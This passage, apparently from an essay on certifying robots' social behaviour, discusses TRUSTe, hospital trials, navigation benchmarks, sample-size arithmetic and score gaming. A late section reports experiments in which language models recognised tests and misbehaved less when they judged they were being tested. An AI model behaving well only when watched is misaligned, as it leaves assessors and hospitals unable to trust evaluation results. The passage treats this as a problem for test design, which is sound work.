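Havens's first point does not answer the example of TRUSTe, which was itself a third party. An outside assessor paid by the companies it assesses may have reasons to be lenient. Havens's account of "ethics" is a better reply to the claim that ethics cannot be certified, because an assessor can check whether a company kept its promises. But he concedes much of Calo's point by defining it this way. If the certificate is about accountability, calling it an ethics certificate gives companies cover by encouraging buyers to believe that the assessor has checked more than it has.

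Calo's examples also support a weaker conclusion than he suggests. TRUSTe got into trouble for skipping checks it had promised, which shows that certifiers need supervision, not that privacy practices cannot be certified. The Commission could act partly because the promise was specific enough to be false. A vaguer seal, awarded for "responsible innovation", would have put the certifier at less risk but served the public worse.

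Law and certification can be combined. The Machinery Regulation sets legal duties, leaves the detail to standards and requires outside certification for some of the riskier products. In an interview with Weng, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson similarly called a robot well designed if its maker would take full responsibility for its actions and governments would license it as safe. She wanted the licence because some corporations are rich enough to accept risks that citizens would rather not run. Calo's objection therefore applies most strongly to a voluntary certificate that companies offer in place of law.

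### Whether manners are easier to certify

Calo's claim that ethics cannot be certified is weaker when applied to manners. People disagree about what ethics requires, and a survey cannot settle the disagreement. But whether ward staff expect a robot to go round conversations is a question of fact, at least on Bicchieri's account of norms, so an assessor could ask them and then watch the robot. The assessor would not need to find out whether the robot respects anybody, because courteous behaviour is enough for most of the purposes that manners serve in a corridor.

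Such facts are local and do not last. A certificate for braking is still informative when the robot moves from Hamburg to Naples, as long as the floors are similar. A certificate for greetings may not hold after a move from the surgical ward to the children's ward. It also goes out of date when the staff change their expectations or the manufacturer updates the software. The annual re-certifications that TRUSTe skipped would matter even more here.

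A quality mark for courtesy could still distract people from a robot's other harms, and the risk is in one way greater because courtesy is pleasant and easy to notice. A hospital might advertise its "certified considerate" robots while they recorded patients' conversations or replaced the porters whom patients liked talking to. A robot can also conform to an unfair norm. The imaginary robot receptionist that asks every visitor to uncover her face might score highly on a test of local manners if the assessor surveyed only people who agreed with the rule.

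An accurate certificate of a robot's social behaviour would have to name the norms, the place, the people consulted, the software version and the date. It might state, for example, that version 4.2 of the robot went around people who were talking on two surgical wards in March, according to the staff and patients there. A manufacturer would find such a narrow claim hard to use in advertising, and a hospital in another city would still have to run its own trial.

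## Testing whether a robot behaves acceptably

Before it runs a trial, the hospital has to decide what to record. It could record what goes wrong when the robot is rude, measure the robot's movements, or ask staff and patients to judge its behaviour, and researchers have proposed tests of all three kinds. How much any of them can show depends on how many encounters the assessors watch, which people they ask, and whether the robot behaves the same way after the trial.

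### Manners as part of safety

Menon and Holthaus, in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, define a robot's social credibility as how closely it follows the norms that apply where people use it. Part of it is static and comes from the design, for example from a built-in rule against following people into the bathroom. The rest is dynamic and depends on how the robot adapts. A home robot may follow a small child into a bedroom, for example, but should stop as the child grows up.

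Menon and Holthaus discuss robots that warn people of danger. A care robot warns its owner that the oven is on but usually leaves them to turn it off, because it is meant to help people do things for themselves. The warning therefore reduces the risk of fire only if the owner responds. If the robot interrupts too often or at bad moments, it loses social credibility, and the owner may start to ignore it or switch it off. The safety function could then fail even though every sensor was working. Menon and Holthaus cite a study in which drivers wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed-warning system even though they agreed that it would be helpful.

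This approach lets an assessor count how often people act on the robot's warnings. The delivery robot might warn a nurse that a box of vaccine has been out of the fridge for too long. But most of its encounters involve no warning, so it could barge through conversations all morning and a safety assessor would have grounds to object only if staff began to ignore its messages. The approach also contains a conflict, because repeating an ignored warning may be necessary for safety but makes the robot more annoying and the next warning easier to ignore.

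### The polite robot and the rude robot

In *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian tested the idea with 30 people in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for experiments. Each participant solved sudoku puzzles while a mobile robot patrolled the house and interrupted four times. It warned that the oven was on, then twice that power plugs were on, and finally that another robot was overheating in the bedroom.

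With 15 of the participants, the robot followed social norms. It said "Excuse me?", approached from the front and kept a suitable distance. With the other 15, it said "Hey!", came up from behind with its head down and passed too close. It greeted them with "Another one, then." The warnings were worded the same for everybody.

People tended to respond better to the polite robot, especially at the second warning about the plugs. Some people with the rude robot got up to look but left the device on, and those who switched off the plugs took longer on average. The polite robot scored 3.96 for likeability and 1.8 for discomfort, compared with 3.58 and 2.29 for the rude one. Holthaus and colleagues write that the polite robot did better on every item, but in their figures the rude robot scored very slightly higher for warmth (2.79 against 2.7).

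The researchers did not expect statistically significant differences from so few people, and they found none. The gap in likeability is 0.38, with a margin of error of about 0.46 for 15 people in each group, so there may be no real difference. The counts of people who acted are just as hard to interpret with such small groups. Suppose 12 of 15 people had obeyed a polite warning and 8 of 15 a rude one. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in four even if politeness made no difference.

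The scripted feedback is another possible cause. The polite robot thanked people who dealt with the hazard and said nothing to those who did not, while the rude robot said "Good" in both cases. People who heard "Good" after ignoring a warning could reasonably conclude that ignoring warnings was fine, which might have made them less likely to respond to later ones, whatever they thought of the robot's manners. The researchers meant the study as preparation for a larger one, and it is too weak to support a certificate.

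Nobody has settled how to measure social credibility either, as Holthaus (2021) notes in *How does a robot's social credibility relate to its perceived trustworthiness?*, which also uses the term a little differently. In this sense, a robot that interrupts a conversation can be credible without being acceptable, because people interrupt conversations too. Holthaus adds that for a behaviour to be credible, people must recognise that the robot is doing it on purpose to be sociable. This condition suits a greeting better than a detour. A robot that goes round two nurses so smoothly that they never notice it follows the corridor norm exactly, but it would earn no credibility.

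An assessor can use a hazard analysis to decide what to look for. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for listing the ethical hazards of an assistive robot, from harm to one person to loss of dignity and loss of cultural diversity. The assessor still has to find out how often the robot causes them.

### Benchmarks for robots that move among people

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks and measurements for comparing systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists eight principles that a benchmark for robots in public should cover: safety, comfort, legibility (people can tell what the robot is trying to do), politeness, social competency, understanding other agents, proactivity, and behaviour that suits the context.

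Social competency means complying with the social, political and legal norms for sharing space. Many of these norms have little to do with efficiency. A robot can't determine whether to pass people on the left or the right by calculating the shortest path, so it has to find out what people do locally. The corridor rule also depends on understanding other agents. Francis and colleagues give almost the same example, in which a robot has to know whether two people are in conversation to pass between them politely. Context can override manners, as when a robot is rushing an emergency drug to a doctor.

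The principles are easier to agree on than the measurements. Francis and colleagues recommend metrics that a computer can calculate from a recorded journey, including collisions, time taken, jerkiness and the closest distance to a person, but none of these measures whether the robot passed between people who were talking to each other.

One metric could even reward a robot for driving between two people who are talking. It measures the share of a journey that the robot spends closer to somebody than a set distance, such as 0.5 metres. Suppose two nurses are talking 1.8 metres apart and the robot is 0.6 metres wide. If it drives through the middle, it stays 0.6 metres from each of them and gets a perfect score. If it politely goes round, through a 0.9-metre gap behind one nurse, it has to pass within 0.3 metres of her back and gets a worse score.

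Francis and colleagues suggest first using such numbers to rule out bad software with little effort, and then asking people about the robot with validated questionnaires. In *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, Pirk, Lee and colleagues (2022) combine a fixed set of scenarios with questionnaires given on the spot, and report that the procedure is repeatable in different buildings. The hospital could similarly have two volunteers talk by a window, send the robot past them, and immediately ask them about it.

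Researchers often don't test whether a robot behaves acceptably. *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers that proposed a navigation method. Only 46 reported any social metric. Sixteen surveyed people on site, and six of those included another method for comparison. Of the 69 papers that used metrics of any kind, 36 gave no reason for their choice. Twenty-six papers claimed to beat the methods they were compared with, but 22 of these used at most two metrics or compared their method with at most two others.

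### Whether the metrics agree with people

In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) tested whether calculated metrics can replace people's opinions. They recorded 24 runs of a real robot in eight situations, such as overtaking someone or meeting them at a blind corner. Seventy people in Italy, Spain and France watched overhead animations of the runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how early it acted to avoid people.

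The team had a program sort the runs into two groups, once using the ratings and once using 11 common metrics. They compared the groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. The agreement was −0.04 with all 11 metrics and 0.54 with the best set of five, which included the robot's speed and its distance from people.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Trepella and colleagues tried all 2,047 possible combinations on the same 24 runs, so the best result was bound to be partly luck, and they did not test the winning combination on new runs. They acknowledge that the animations also left out what it is like to have the robot beside you. None of the eight situations involved people standing and talking, so the hospital could have learned little about the corridor rule even from a perfect match.

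*Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* (2022) surveyed researchers in the field about which characteristics and metrics would make a good general benchmark of conformity to social norms. It also discussed whether robots should follow human norms or have norms of their own. Nobody can score a benchmark without first answering that question. For example, if people want a robot to wait by the wall where a colleague would say "excuse me" and squeeze past, a test based on human manners will wrongly fail a robot that waits.

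*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) lists "Consideration of Social Norms" as one of four dimensions of interaction quality that the project's researchers agreed on at a workshop. This dimension covers whether the robot behaves as people expect and whether they find it an appropriate partner to interact with. For a robot that cleans a pedestrian underpass, the project looked at passers-by, who, much like visitors in a hospital corridor, know little about the robot and have no wish to use it. The project asked them to do less than it would ask of a user, so the evaluation concentrated on whether they could understand the robot at once and accept its presence.

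### Judges from the ward

Malle and colleagues would let the people who have to live with the robot decide whether it behaves acceptably. In the game described earlier, members of the community correct the norms of a simulated robot. Their wider plan repeats this in rounds, first in text, then in virtual reality and live encounters. The physical robot starts work only when the evaluations show that it obeys norms reliably and people find it trustworthy.

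Judges of this kind can notice things that a distance sensor cannot, for example that two nurses looking at a chart are having a conversation, or that an apology sounded sarcastic. The robot could also compare the feedback from all its teachers and ask for clarification where they contradict one another. If the day staff want it to announce itself at every door and the night staff want silence, the hospital would learn of the conflict before the robot woke anyone.

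But the plan uses the same process for teaching and testing. A robot may learn to handle the 40 situations in which people corrected it and still fail in a new one. The last round should therefore use new situations and judges who took no part in the teaching.

New judges are also useful because people get used to robots. Researchers told Francis and colleagues that newcomers were less forgiving of a robot's errors than robotics researchers, who were less forgiving than the staff who looked after the robots every day. If the same 50 people judge the delivery robot each month and their approval rises, the robot may have improved or they may have become more patient. Malle's team also set no pass mark, so the hospital would have to choose one and work out how much evidence it needs.

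### How many trials and how many judges

Suppose that each trial is one encounter in which the robot could break the corridor norm, and that it does so with probability p each time, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a breach is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A robot that breaches a norm in at least 1% of trials has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a breach. So if a robot completes about 300 trials without one, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that its breach rate is below 1 in 100. As a rule of thumb, when there are no breaches, the 95% upper limit on the breach rate is 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials. One breach in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

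The table shows how robots of different quality would fare if the hospital required 300 clean trials. The last column is based on a robot that encounters 40 conversations a day.

| True breach rate | Chance of passing | Conversations interrupted in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | About 1 |
| 1 in 200 | 22% | 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 12 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.2% | 24 |

A robot with half the breach rate that the standard allows would still fail the test more than three times out of four. Manufacturers would therefore want to try again, but repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence that the robot meets the standard. A robot with a breach rate of exactly 1 in 100 has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts, so a certificate should include the number of attempts.

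Approval ratings need a different calculation. If 40 of 50 judges find the robot's behaviour acceptable, the approval rate is 80%, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percentage points. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. If the hospital had set a pass mark of 75%, it could not tell whether the robot had met it. Halving the margin takes four times as many judges, and 200 people is more than most wards can find. Asking the same 50 people about ten encounters each does not produce 500 independent opinions, because someone who dislikes the robot will probably mark it down every time.

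### Encounters and people outside the sample

These calculations assume that the trials and judges are a random sample of the encounters and people the certificate covers. Suppose all 300 trials involved two people facing each other, but one conversation in ten on the ward is between people standing side by side. If the robot always drives through those, it breaks the norm in at least 10% of its encounters despite passing every trial.

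A random sample of 300 conversations on the ward would almost certainly have exposed this fault, but it would be less likely to expose rare ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is in sign language, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. The hospital therefore needs randomly chosen ordinary encounters to estimate the overall fault rate, and staged encounters to check rare but important cases.

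The people in the sample matter just as much. Francis and colleagues relay reports of robots that had a good record of avoiding collisions with their developers but then ran into visitors. The developers had probably learned, without realising it, to keep out of the way, so the robots' good record partly reflected the developers' behaviour.

An approval rate can hide the same kind of problem. Suppose the 50 judges are 40 staff and 10 patients. If all the staff approve and all the patients object, the approval rate is 80%, the same as if one in five of each group objected. The hospital should report the groups separately, although ten patients give only a rough idea of what patients in general think. If the hospital wants to know only what the 60 people who work on one ward think, and it asks 50 of them at random, the margin of error shrinks from 11 points to under 5, but it can't use their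 answers to estimate approval on another ward.

### When the norms or the software change

Norms differ between places and keep changing, which is a good reason to limit what a certificate claims about a robot's manners. A hospital can still learn something useful from a test on one ward in one month. An expiry date deals with gradual change, provided the hospital repeats the survey. With 50 people in each survey, the hospital could reliably detect only a fall of about 25 percentage points or more, so it could easily miss a drop from 80% to 70%. It would be sensible to repeat the test early if the robot moves to another ward or complaints increase.

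Assessors could also test how well a robot learns local norms. *NormGym* (2026) puts an artificial newcomer into a simulated community with a hidden norm. The newcomer has 200 steps to do its own task and work out the norm from what others do and public sanctions. The test then checks whether it applies the norm in new situations, including on layouts it has not seen. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so the newcomer cannot rely on what it already knows about manners. Passing such a test would be some evidence that a robot could adapt to a new ward, but it would not show that the robot behaves well on any particular one.

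Software updates raise a similar difficulty, because an update that improves the robot's route planning might also change how it behaves around people who are talking. Staging 300 encounters every fortnight would be too much work. Francis and colleagues suggest keeping a set of standard scenarios to check that new software has not brought back old faults.

Engineers can check some requirements without moving the robot. In *Towards Robots for Social Engagement*, Cucco, Fisher and colleagues describe formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. In one form, a program examines every possible run of a model of the robot, whereas a trial examines only a sample. Engineers could use this program after each update to prove that the planner never chooses a path between two people marked as talking while another route is open. The proof would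 not show that the camera marks the right people or that the staff want the robot to take the detour. Cucco and colleagues treat what the staff want as a separate matter of validating the requirements.

Neither method fully suits a robot that learns while in use, since its behaviour can change between updates. Its certificate would have to cover limits on what it may learn, or someone would have to keep monitoring it.

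### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Once hospitals use a score to choose robots, manufacturers will work to improve that score. If it counts only interruptions, a robot that stops whenever it sees two people and never delivers anything will score best. Menon and Holthaus similarly note that a robot that is switched off cannot lose social credibility. Francis and colleagues therefore include measures such as failure to make progress, and a hospital could set a minimum for on-time deliveries as well as a maximum for interruptions.

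Adding measures does not remove the problem, because somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Chhetri's review found that whenever researchers combined measures into a weighted average, they chose the weights arbitrarily. The hospital could publish the results separately and let the ward staff decide which matter most. It should also keep some test situations secret and change them from time to time, so that a manufacturer cannot prepare the robot for two volunteers at one window.

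### Behaving well only during the test

A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the car's emissions only while the test lasted. A robot that had learned from people's frowns to behave acceptably only when watched would also pass its test, even though neither the robot nor its designers intended to deceive anyone.

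The concern is stronger for robots that use language models. Experiments published in 2025 found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some misbehaved less when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. Those experiments involved text and software tasks, so they do not show that a delivery robot would do the same. But a hospital trial contains many clues that it is a test, such as volunteers who stand on the same spot all morning and an assessor with a clipboard. A robot with a fixed penalty for interruptions does not use these clues, though the people around it may still behave unusually during the trial.

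The natural remedy is to compare the robot's behavior in the test with its behavior in ordinary service. Suppose it committed no breaches in 300 trials, and observers then see 6 in 300 ordinary encounters. If the true rate had stayed the same, each breach would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance that all six came after the test would be about 1 in 64. That would justify investigating the cause. The robot might behave differently when it is tested, but the corridors might equally have been busier after the test, or the test volunteers might have stood in more convenient places than nurses do.

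The robot's records are not enough for this comparison because they omit any conversation its camera missed. Complaints are incomplete too, because busy staff report only some of what annoys them. The hospital needs people to watch a random sample of encounters, or separate cameras, which would create a privacy problem in a corridor full of patients. Human observers could watch 50 encounters a month. If they saw no breaches for six months and the software had not changed, the ward would have as much evidence as the original test provided, and all of it would come from the corridor where the robot works.
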